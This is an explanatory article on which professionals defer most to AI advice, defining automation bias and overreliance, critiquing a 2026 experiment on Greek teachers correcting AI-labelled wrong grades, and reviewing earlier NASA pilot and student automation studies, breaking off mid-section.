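# Which professionals defer most to AI: age, qualifications, experience and confidence with technology

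## What deferring to an AI means and how studies measure it

Many professionals now work with AI systems that supply a first version of a judgement, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a sales forecast. The professional must then check that output and correct any errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) reported that Greek teachers who were younger, more highly educated and more confident with technology deferred most to an AI's unduly harsh grade.

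Deference means letting an AI system's output stand, or moving one's own judgement towards it. It can be the right choice, as when a pharmacist accepts a correct warning. It is a problem when the output is wrong, and researchers have several terms for deferring in that case.

### Automation bias, overreliance, under-reliance and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following a wrong automated recommendation (a commission error) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, cites the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which uses these two terms. The idea is older than present-day AI; *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces it to research on aviation.

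A doctor whose prescribing software warns of dangerous drug combinations makes an omission error if she signs a prescription for a dangerous pair when the software gives no warning. She makes a commission error if she withdraws a drug the patient needs after a false warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants failed to detect 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than participants who had no such software.

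*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, further distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, the person knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. For example, an auditor who never opens the invoice shows weak bias, while one who reads it, notices the mismatch and still signs shows strong bias. More time for checking might help the first auditor but seems unlikely to help the second.

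Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when a tax adviser removes a deduction that the software correctly proposed.

Overreliance and automation bias overlap a good deal, and Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. But the terms differ in two ways. Overreliance involves accepting advice, so it excludes omission errors, where there is no advice to accept. Automation bias is also a claim about what caused an error, while overreliance describes only the result. A tired translator who lets a machine's mistake through has over-relied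 on the machine, but if she would have missed the same mistake in a colleague's draft, the automation had little to do with her error.

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm. A stock planner shows it if she stops using a forecasting program after one bad month but keeps consulting a colleague whose forecasts miss by just as much. The term goes back to forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024), people in those experiments who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same one.

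Trust differs from all of these because it is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while deference is behaviour. Love and colleagues cite several experiments in which trust and deference diverged, so a survey in which one age group reports more trust in AI does not establish that this group lets more errors through.

### Age, qualifications, experience and confidence

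Public discussion of who is good with AI tends to blend four characteristics into one picture, the young, well-trained, tech-savvy early adopter. They are separate things:

- age;
- qualifications, meaning degrees and professional certificates;
- professional experience, meaning years of practice in one's occupation;
- technological confidence, meaning a person's own rating of their skill or ease with technology.

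A fifth characteristic is AI experience, meaning how long or how often a person has used AI tools. A trainee who has used a chatbot daily for three years has more AI experience than a surgeon with thirty years of practice who first opened one last week.

Qualifications and experience don't always match, even within one profession. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested Swedish primary care physicians and medical students on diagnosing ear infections. Of the 34 participants with eleven or more years of clinical work, 11 were still in specialist training. The researchers grouped participants by years of work because "trainee" covered both new and experienced doctors.

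Technological confidence is the most loosely defined of the five. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, note that earlier researchers had measured "technology expertise" through attitudes to automation, experience with computers and innovativeness in IT, among other things. They used two questionnaires, one on how much a person likes to engage with technology and one on how far the person feels in control of it. Neither tests skill, so a high self-rating may be accurate but has to be checked separately.

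Age and professional experience are hard to tell apart because a professional's age equals the age at which she entered the occupation, plus her years of practice and any years away from it. If everybody entered at 25 and stayed, every 50-year-old would have 25 years of practice, and no statistical method could separate the effect of age from that of experience. To separate them, researchers need people who started late or took time away, such as a teacher who qualified at 42 or a nurse who took ten years off. There may be few of these people, and they may be unusual in other ways. Age is also tied to the decade in which a person trained and the technology available then. So a finding about "younger" professionals could be a finding about less experienced ones, or about people who grew up with computers, unless the sample includes enough late starters to settle it.

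### Measures of deference

The plainest measure is accuracy when the AI is wrong:

accuracy when the AI is wrong = right final answers / all cases in which the AI was wrong

Final accuracy after seeing an AI's advice matters to patients, but it is a poor measure of deference because it also depends on skill. In a study by Hedman and colleagues, 259 participants classified 21 images of eardrums as normal or as one of two conditions, then saw the same images in a new order with suggestions from a fictitious AI. One of the researchers had made up the suggestions, and those for three images were wrong. On those three, physicians with eleven or more years of work ended up right 36% of the time, and physicians with five years or fewer 24%. Without the AI, the two groups had scored 56% and 40% on the same images. The more experienced physicians therefore lost 20 percentage points and the newer ones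 16, although final accuracy alone would suggest that the more experienced group deferred less.

To separate the two, researchers need to know what a person thought before the AI's advice arrived. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and in 20 of them participants answered first, saw the advice and could then revise. Hedman and colleagues' two rounds give the same kind of record:

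| First answer | AI's suggestion | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

Two measures come out of the middle rows, where the first answer and the AI's suggestion differed in correctness:

share of correct first answers kept against wrong advice = correct first answers kept / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

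share of wrong first answers corrected after right advice = wrong first answers corrected / all wrong first answers that met right advice

In the Swedish data the first share is 148 of 322, or 46%, and the second is 784 of 1,530, or 51%. Researchers call them relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, and *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sets out the formulas. Neither share means much without the other, because a person who ignores the AI altogether scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who copies it every time scores the reverse. The 223 German dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested on images of skin lesions came close to ignoring the AI. They kept 487 of 569 correct first answers against wrong advice (86%) but corrected only 139 of 1,384 wrong ones after right advice (10%).

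Researchers count overreliance in different ways. On what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, any wrong final answer after wrong advice is overreliance, even if the person was wrong to begin with. By that count, the Swedish rate is 585 of 777, or 75%. Counting only people who started out right and then changed to a wrong answer gives a rate of 174 of 322, or 54%, from the same set of answers.

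Even the stricter count contains some noise. In 284 cases, a Swedish participant began with the right answer, saw the AI agree, and then switched to a wrong one. That is 9% of the cases in which both were right, and the AI's advice can hardly have caused the switch. Presumably, the AI also did not cause some of the 174 switches, each by one participant on one image, that look like deference. Skill still affects the stricter count too, because a novice's correct first answer is more likely to be a lucky guess, and giving up a guess when a usually accurate system disagrees is not foolish.

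Experiments that ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may show people at their most careful. Making people commit to a view first is a known remedy for overreliance, called cognitive forcing, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that helped. In many workplaces, the AI's output is already on the screen when the checker arrives. The experiments also include few professionals, since 20 of the 22 in that review used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay.

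For answers on a numerical scale, such as grades or prices, researchers can measure how far a person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a teacher would give an essay 8 out of 10, the AI proposes 5, and the teacher settles on 6.5. The weight of advice is (6.5 − 8) / (5 − 8) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the AI's score. A value of 0 means she did not move, and 1 means she adopted the AI's score. People sometimes overshoot the advice, which gives a value above 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* puts this at about 6% of cases in the literature and, as is common, counts such values as 1. The formula is undefined if the advice equals the first answer, because there is nothing to move towards.

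Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. The researchers found no evidence that age made a difference, but the test was coarse because it compared the average ages of whole samples and included advice from people as well as from algorithms.

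Weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good. Moving halfway toward the advice is often sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. An average weight can also mislead about what individuals do. As Love and colleagues explain, a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully 30% of the time has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising.

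To test whether people defer because the adviser is an AI, which none of these measures shows, researchers vary the label on the advice. They show everyone the same piece of work with the same wrong judgement attached, and tell a randomly chosen half that the judgement came from an AI and the other half that it came from, say, a colleague. The label effect is the difference in how the two halves treat the judgement. Since only the label varies, any difference beyond chance must come from it.

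### An example with two groups

One group can show a larger label effect than another and still let fewer errors through. Suppose two groups of teachers check wrong grades, some labelled as a colleague's and some as an AI's. Group A corrects 80% of the wrong grades labelled as a colleague's and 60% of those labelled as an AI's, while Group B corrects 50% of each.

Group A has a label effect of 20 percentage points and group B has none, yet group A catches 60 of every 100 AI errors and group B catches only 50. "Most deferential" could fairly describe either group A, whom the AI label sways most, or group B, which lets the most AI errors stand. A head teacher choosing someone to check an AI's marking should prefer group A despite its bias, because group B misses half of all errors, whatever their label.

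A hypothetical group C corrects 40% of wrong human grades and 55% of wrong AI grades. Its label effect is reversed, which is algorithm aversion, and in this test the aversion helps group C catch more AI errors than group B. But if group C is equally suspicious of the AI's correct grades, it will spoil some of them, and this harm would not show up in an experiment that contains only wrong grades.

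### Comparing groups

Claims about who defers most are claims about differences between groups. If a study finds a statistically significant label effect among younger professionals but not among older ones, that does not show that the young are more susceptible, though readers often conclude that it does.

In a hypothetical study, the AI label pushes grades 0.5 points further from the correct mark in one group and 0.3 points in another. Each estimate has a standard error (the typical amount it would vary from sample to sample) of 0.2. By convention, an effect is significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, so the first effect, at 2.5, is significant and the second, at 1.5, is not. But the difference between the groups is only 0.2 points, with a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, which puts it 0.7 standard errors from zero. If the label had the same effect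 in both groups, chance would produce a difference at least that big about half the time.

Group size alone can also make two groups look different when the effect is the same in both. If the effect is 0.4 points in each group, it is statistically significant in a large group with a standard error of 0.15 but not in a small one with a standard error of 0.3.

To show that an effect differs between two groups, researchers need to test the groups against each other. They estimate the difference between the two effects, usually with an interaction term, and report how uncertain that difference is. Even with such a test, trying more characteristics makes a false positive more likely. With eight independent splits of a sample (by age, degree, subject and so on) and no true difference in any of them, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the usual 5% level is about one in three.

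## The experiment with Greek teachers

The idea that young, well-qualified professionals who are confident with technology defer most to AI comes from an experiment by Goulas and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026. They gave 1,339 working teachers in Greece a piece of student work that already carried a wrong grade. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others read that an AI had. Each teacher then decided what grade the work deserved.

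### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited teachers through official school e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. They left out evening, vocational and special-education schools. The online task concerned a hypothetical student, so no real grade was at stake. The median teacher finished the 21 questions in 7.2 minutes.

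Before the main task, the teachers stated their age, degrees, subject and years of teaching, and rated their own technological literacy. They also graded a sample exercise, which gave the researchers a baseline measure of each teacher's leniency.

For the main task, each teacher saw an exercise that matched her subject area: mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek. The student's answer had five elements, and a bullet-point list stated whether each one was correct. With it came a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A computer randomly assigned the teachers to four conditions:

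| | Label: a human colleague gave the 5 | Label: an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five elements correct, so the work deserves 8 | Harsh error, human label | Harsh error, AI label |
| One of five elements correct, so the work deserves 2 | Lenient error, human label | Lenient error, AI label |

The AI grading in the scenarios was fictional. The researchers wrote the scenarios with a focus group of three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist. They then had ChatGPT-4o grade exercises to check that the mistakes in the scenarios resembled those a real AI makes.

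Each teacher entered one grade from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between that grade and the correct one. In the harsh condition, where the correct grade was 8, a teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

The checklist limits what the experiment can show about catching errors. A teacher didn't have to find any mistakes, because the list had already marked them. She only had to count the correct elements, notice that the total did not match a 5, and be willing to overrule whoever had given it. Goulas and colleagues chose this design to isolate reluctance to override an AI. They note that real grading involves ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue, which could make teachers rely on the AI more or could prompt them to think harder for themselves.

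The suggested grade was also wrong every time, so the experiment has no measure of under-reliance.

### The effect of the AI label

The AI label widened the gap when the error was harsh, and had no detectable effect when the error was lenient:

| Error | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (677 teachers) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.200 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
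| Lenient (662 teachers) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Silicon Canals, a website that published a close reading of the study, points out that the averages in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. The pattern is the same in both.

The paper's headline figure, a gap 22% larger under the AI label, is the adjusted difference divided by the raw average under the human label (0.300 / 1.384). The raw averages differ by only 14% (0.200 / 1.384). The adjusted figure compares teachers within the same county and subject field, and allows for gender, age, education, experience and initial leniency, among other things. Adjusting is legitimate in a randomised experiment because chance can leave the groups slightly unequal, but readers will probably mistake "22% larger" for a comparison of the raw averages. The confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36% of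 the human-label average, so the data are compatible with either figure.

The effect is modest in grade points. If no teacher had gone above 8, the average final grade would have been about 6.6 under the human label and 6.4 under the AI label. Teachers left nearly half of a three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, so most of the failure to correct was not due to the AI label.

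The averages also don't show how many teachers let the grade stand. A difference of 0.3 could mean that one teacher in ten left a 5 she would otherwise have corrected to 8, or that all of them raised the grade by slightly less. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from the university of one of the researchers, says the AI label substantially reduced the likelihood of correction, but a difference in average distance can't establish that.

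The harsh result held when Goulas and colleagues let over-grading and under-grading cancel out, when they dropped teachers whose grades fell on the far side of the correct one, and when they moved the correct grade up or down by a point.

The estimate for lenient errors is much less precise. Its confidence interval extends to 0.412, so the AI label could have had as large an effect on these errors as the 0.300 estimated for harsh ones. The larger gaps for lenient errors under both labels may partly reflect the teachers' tendency to be generous. As Silicon Canals observes, generosity moves a grade towards the correct answer when that answer is 8 and away from it when it is 2.

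To show that the direction of the error matters, the researchers needed to test whether the two effects differed. They report a statistically significant difference in a model that combined all the teachers. A rough calculation from the separate results gives weaker evidence. The two effects differ by about 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.28 if the estimates are independent, so the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. A combined model can be more precise, but the contrast between harsh and lenient errors may depend on how the model is set up.

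If the harsh and lenient conditions get equal weight, the average gap is almost the same under the human label (1.66) and the AI label (1.70). The experiment therefore shows that teachers deferred more to an AI only when its results are split by the direction of the error.

The public record doesn't show that the researchers planned that split. They registered the study in advance, a practice meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. The public entry, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, describes 600 teachers in two groups of 300, one for each label. The main outcome was to be the teacher's grade and how close it came to the first grader's. The entry mentions different scenarios of student answers, which might cover harsh and lenient errors, but it doesn't specify them. It lists no comparison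 between kinds of teachers. Part of the entry is closed to the public, so the full plan may be more detailed, but based on what is public, the subgroup results are best read as exploratory.

### Differences between groups of teachers

Goulas and colleagues split the teachers by one characteristic at a time and estimated the effect of the AI label within each group. For harsh errors, four groups stood out:

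| Group | Effect of the AI label on the gap | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Under 51 | 0.463 (p < 0.001) | Older teachers: small, not significant |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 0.442 (p < 0.001) | Bachelor's degree only: small, not significant |
| High self-rated technological literacy | 0.486 (p < 0.05) | Low self-rated literacy: small, not significant |
| Humanities | 0.533 (p < 0.001) | Science and mathematics: small, not significant |

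The effect was 0.394 for men and 0.260 for women, but the difference was not significant. The effect also did not vary significantly with teaching experience, study abroad, school location or initial leniency. For lenient errors, the label had no significant effect in any group.

The table gives good evidence that the AI label affected the younger teachers, the postgraduates and the humanities teachers, but much weaker evidence that it affected them more than other teachers. Showing that requires testing the groups against each other. The researchers ran such interaction tests, but the main text gives no estimate or p-value for the differences by age, degree, technological literacy or subject. They report that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age, and advise interpreting the differences cautiously. However, overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference.

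A rough calculation suggests that the age difference could be due to chance. The effect was 0.300 among all teachers and 0.463 among the younger half. If the two halves were equal in size, the effect among the older half was about 0.14, which makes the difference about 0.33 points. The standard error for the whole sample is about 0.10, so it would be about 0.14 for each half and about 0.20 for the difference between them. The difference is then about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten. The real calculation would differ somewhat, partly because age is missing for 170 of the 1,339 teachers, but it still seems fair to treat the age difference as a hint.

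The number of comparisons weakens the case further. The researchers examined at least nine characteristics, each for harsh and for lenient errors, and mention no correction for multiple comparisons in the main text. Most of the effects within groups are too strong to be chance results of repeated testing, but with so many comparisons, a difference between two groups could easily appear by chance.

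#### What the groups were

"Younger" in this study means under 51, the median age. The average teacher in the sample was almost 50 and had taught for about 20 years. The researchers compared their sample with census figures, which put the average Greek schoolteacher at 40, about a decade below the cutoff for the younger group. The finding that younger teachers deferred more is therefore little evidence about people at the start of their careers, who are probably the ones most readers picture.

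The split by technological literacy has the same problem. Teachers rated themselves on a scale from −5 to +5, and the median rating was 4, so a teacher who gave herself a 3 counted as having low technological literacy. The split therefore compares very confident teachers with a group that includes both fairly confident and unconfident ones. Nobody tested the teachers' skill with technology.

The sample was also unusually well qualified, as 8% of the teachers held a doctorate, compared with about 2% of Greek schoolteachers. This need not bias a comparison between degree holders, but it fits with the researchers' view that their findings apply most directly to relatively senior teachers.

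The comparison between subjects has another problem, because humanities and science teachers marked different exercises. The AI's grade might have been harder to overrule because of the Greek exercises themselves rather than the people who teach the humanities. Goulas and colleagues suggest that AI advice has more influence where the criteria for a good answer are open to interpretation. That's plausible for essay marking in general, but in this experiment a checklist specified which elements were correct in every subject.

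The four groups also overlap. A 45-year-old theology teacher with a master's degree and complete confidence in her computer skills belongs to all of them. If younger teachers are more likely to have postgraduate degrees, the age and degree results could largely reflect the same effect. The reported results split teachers by one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show whether age would still matter among teachers with the same degree, or whether confidence would still matter among teachers of the same age.

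The result for teaching experience goes against the explanation that younger teachers defer more because they have less practice at grading. On average, the teachers had graduated 27 years earlier but had taught for only 20, so age and experience were not interchangeable in this sample. If inexperience explained the age difference, the effect should also have varied with experience, but it did not vary detectably. The lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that the effect didn't vary, however, especially given how imprecise the other subgroup comparisons are.

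#### Are these teachers the least likely to catch AI errors?

According to the paper's summary for general readers, deference was strongest among younger, highly educated and tech-confident teachers. The conclusion describes these teachers as especially prone to accepting an overly harsh AI grade. The caution about overlapping intervals appears only in the results section.

Monash University's press release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* went further and said that these teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. It also quoted Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, as saying that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". A Ukrainian news article, OBOZ.UA's *Учителя доверяют ИИ, даже когда он ошибается*, repeated both claims.

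The Korean reporter 장 wrote in *젊고 똑똑할수록 AI에 더 잘 낚인다?* that the AI had no influence on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less comfortable with technology. That treats a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes a more accurate version from Megalokonomou, that the pattern was "most pronounced" among these teachers.

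The subgroup results measure how much the gap between each group's grades and the correct grade changed when the label changed from human to AI. Finding out who is least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade requires comparing the groups' gaps under the AI label alone. The group that responds more to the label can still be the better checker, as with the two hypothetical groups of teachers who checked wrong grades.

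The main text doesn't give the average gap for each group under each label, so it cannot support the press release's wording. Goulas and colleagues have deposited the anonymised data in a public archive, openICPSR. A simple comparison of averages in that data would answer the question for this sample, but only for harsh errors that a checklist had made plain.

### Whether harshness made the AI seem competent

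Teachers deferred to an AI more than to a colleague only when it was too strict. Goulas and colleagues propose that this is because people see harshness as a sign of competence. They cite a 1983 paper by Amabile, *Brilliant but Cruel*, on how people perceive negative evaluators. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that people read strictness in an AI as competence.

The evidence comes from ratings. After entering a grade, each teacher rated whoever had given the 5 on five qualities: ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. The scale again ran from −5 to +5. The researchers then carried out a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate factor, such as perceived ability. It multiplies two estimates:

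indirect effect = change in the rating due to the AI label × change in the gap for each extra point of rating

Suppose the AI label raised perceived ability by 1 point, and each extra point of perceived ability was associated with a gap 0.2 points wider. The indirect effect through perceived ability would be 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. The rest of the total effect is the direct effect, which perceived ability does not account for.

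For harsh errors, the estimated indirect effect was 0.218 points through ability and 0.143 through responsibility. Goulas and colleagues divide these by the total effect of 0.300 and report that ability accounts for about 73% of it and responsibility for about 47%. The indirect effects through comprehension, fairness and intent were not significant.

These shares add up to 120%, so they can't be separate parts of one effect. The researchers seem to have analysed each rating on its own, because their results list a different direct effect for each, such as 0.124 for ability and 0.196 for responsibility. A single analysis of all five ratings would give only one direct effect. The ratings also overlap a great deal, since a teacher who thinks a grader able is likely to think it responsible too. Separate analyses therefore count part of the same effect more than once, which is also how Silicon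 Canals explains the total.

The shares may be too high even individually. For each of the five ratings, the indirect and direct effects add up to about 0.34 points, not 0.300, so the total effect appears to be slightly larger in the mediation analysis than in the main analysis. If 0.34 is the right total, ability accounts for about 64% of it and responsibility for about 42%.

#### A conflict over perceived ability

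The sign of the ability result poses a more serious problem. The researchers interpret the positive indirect effect to mean that the AI label raised perceived ability, and that teachers who thought the grader more able left more of its error in place. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both the harsh and the lenient conditions. Megalokonomou also told Dolan that teachers rated the AI as less competent than a colleague.

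If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the first number in the multiplication is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second is negative too. A negative second number would mean that teachers who thought more highly of the grader's ability corrected its harsh grade more fully, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation.

The plain averages and the adjusted estimates could conceivably point in opposite directions, but the paper doesn't report this. The main text gives the average ability rating for each kind of error but doesn't split it by label or report the two numbers that were multiplied. Until somebody reconciles these statements, the 73% figure is poor evidence that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it was capable.

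For lenient errors, the total effect of the label was indistinguishable from zero, so there was little for the ratings to explain. The account is at least consistent, because teachers rated the AI lower than the colleague on all five qualities, lower ratings went with smaller gaps, and all five indirect effects were negative. Teachers seem to have corrected the AI's lenient errors more firmly because they thought less of it.

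#### Who gained or lost from being strict

The claim about strictness also has a weakness. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, and the researchers base the claim on this gap being smaller when the grade was harsh. The gap can shrink because the AI's rating rises or because the colleague's falls. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers changed their view of the human grader when the grade was harsh rather than lenient, but did not change their view of the AI.

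Across both labels, the average ability rating was 0.670 for harsh errors and 1.033 for lenient ones. If the AI's rating stayed the same and the groups were about equal in size, the colleague's rating must have been about 0.7 points lower when the grade was harsh. Strictness therefore seems to have lowered the colleague's rating without raising or lowering the AI's.

This allows for another explanation of the main result. Perhaps teachers dislike a colleague who undermarks a student and readily overrule that colleague, but don't mind when an AI is strict. The AI label would then widen the gap even if teachers had no special respect for AI. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because every teacher who saw the 5 was told that a colleague or an AI had given it.

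#### Ratings that came after the grade

Even if all the signs agreed, the ratings could not prove what caused the deference. Differences between the labelled groups are causal because the researchers assigned the labels at random, but teachers formed their own opinions of the grader. Some other trait might influence both the opinion and the grade. For example, a teacher in a hurry might leave the 5 alone and then tick a mildly favourable rating for everything.

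The order of the questions makes this worse. The teachers gave their ratings after grading, so the rating questions couldn't influence the grade, but the grade could influence the ratings. A teacher who has let a 5 stand has a reason to tell herself that the grader was competent. Silicon Canals raises this possibility, and the researchers describe the mediation results as suggestive rather than fully causal.

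A better test would randomly vary the grader's apparent competence, for instance by showing some teachers a record of accurate grades and others a record of mistakes. Goulas and colleagues recommend such experiments. Two later registrations by members of the team also bear on the open questions. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) plan to vary the strictness of the AI's recommendations in *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) plan to include teachers who grade without AI, which would provide a baseline that the Greek experiment lacked.

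### What the teachers thought of AI grading

At the end of the survey, the teachers answered questions about their use of AI and their views on AI grading. Nearly half (48%) used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, while 26% had never tried them. Only 16% actively encouraged colleagues to use them, and 56% rarely or never did so.

The teachers were less positive about letting AI grade. On a scale from −5 to +5, their answers averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on whether they would be willing to let it grade, and −1.33 on whether this would be ethical. Opinions varied widely, with standard deviations of about 3 points on each question, so many teachers were enthusiastic and many were firmly opposed.

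Some teachers explained their doubts in an open comment box. One asked whether an AI could take account of a student's absence through illness. Another wondered how to grade a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. About three in four of the comments that expressed reservations concerned moral matters like these, and about one in four concerned technical limits, such as whether an AI is suited to grading the humanities. The paper doesn't give the number of comments.

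Megalokonomou told Dolan that the most surprising finding was the difference between what teachers said about AI and how they behaved, and that distrust had not made them more vigilant. On average, the teachers were lukewarm about AI grading, yet they corrected a harsh AI grade less than a harsh human one. But this doesn't show that the sceptics themselves deferred. The teachers who left the AI's 5 unchanged might have been mostly those who liked AI grading, and the published averages would look the same.

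Splitting the teachers by their answers to the attitude questions would not easily settle this, because they answered those questions after the experiment. About half of them had just seen an AI credited with an obviously wrong grade, which may have lowered their opinion of AI grading. The teachers rated their own technological literacy before they saw any label, so those ratings don't have this problem. But a teacher can be very sure of her computer skills and still think that no machine should grade a child, so the result for tech-confident teachers can't be read as a result for teachers who trust AI.

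## Earlier experiments with pilots and older users of automation

Psychologists were studying who catches a machine's mistakes long before anyone used AI to grade schoolwork. Much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits, where by the 1990s computers calculated routes, monitored the engines and gave pilots instructions for responding to faults. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran a series of experiments in which they made these aids fail at chosen moments. Like the Greek teachers, the pilots received a wrong answer from the computer and could see the evidence against it.

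### A false engine-fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission errors and commission errors.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the engine alert system gave a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators they could check for an engine fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

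Many of the pilots may have believed they had seen other signs of fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none had been present. She calls this phantom memory. It is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask professionals how carefully they check a computer's output, since respondents can sincerely misremember what they did.

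The false alarm shows that trained pilots can make a serious commission error. It can't show which pilots are most prone to it, because nearly all of them made the same mistake, leaving almost no variation for age or experience to explain. It also can't show how much the automation contributed, as pilots might have reacted the same way to a shout from a colleague. Aviation Today mentions a relevant separate study, in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

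### Students with and without an automated aid

The clearest evidence that an automated aid can cause people to miss things comes from students rather than pilots. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates at a desktop flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press.

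There were 100 events over eight trials. The aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions given |
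| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still did better overall than students without the aid, because it was usually right.

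Errors were more closely associated with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring than with exaggerated faith in it. The correlation with this feeling was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors (0 means no association, and 1 a perfect one). Exaggerated faith does not explain the errors, because students underestimated the aid on average. They thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But the students, like the Greek teachers, gave these ratings only after the task.

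Skitka then asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction miss the contrary evidence or see it and dismiss it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied between choices. The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), so students had no general preference for the computer. They mostly went with whichever source was more reliable.

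Skitka concluded that the students at the simulator had not looked at the other instruments before acting. This corresponds to the weak form of automation bias, and is one reason to doubt that expertise would protect anybody, since skill at reading gauges doesn't help a pilot who doesn't look at them. The explanation fits the Greek experiment less well, because the teachers had the evidence beside the wrong grade. One difference is that Skitka's students knew how reliable each source was, while the teachers had to judge the grader for themselves.

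The students also fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges, which the average of 0.01 does not show. Of the about ten personality traits that Skitka measured, only closed-mindedness was associated with favouring the computer. The correlation was weak (0.26) and could easily be chance, given how many traits she tested.

### Crews, training and accountability

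Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias by running the simulator task again with 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. She also varied the training and showed half of the participants the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

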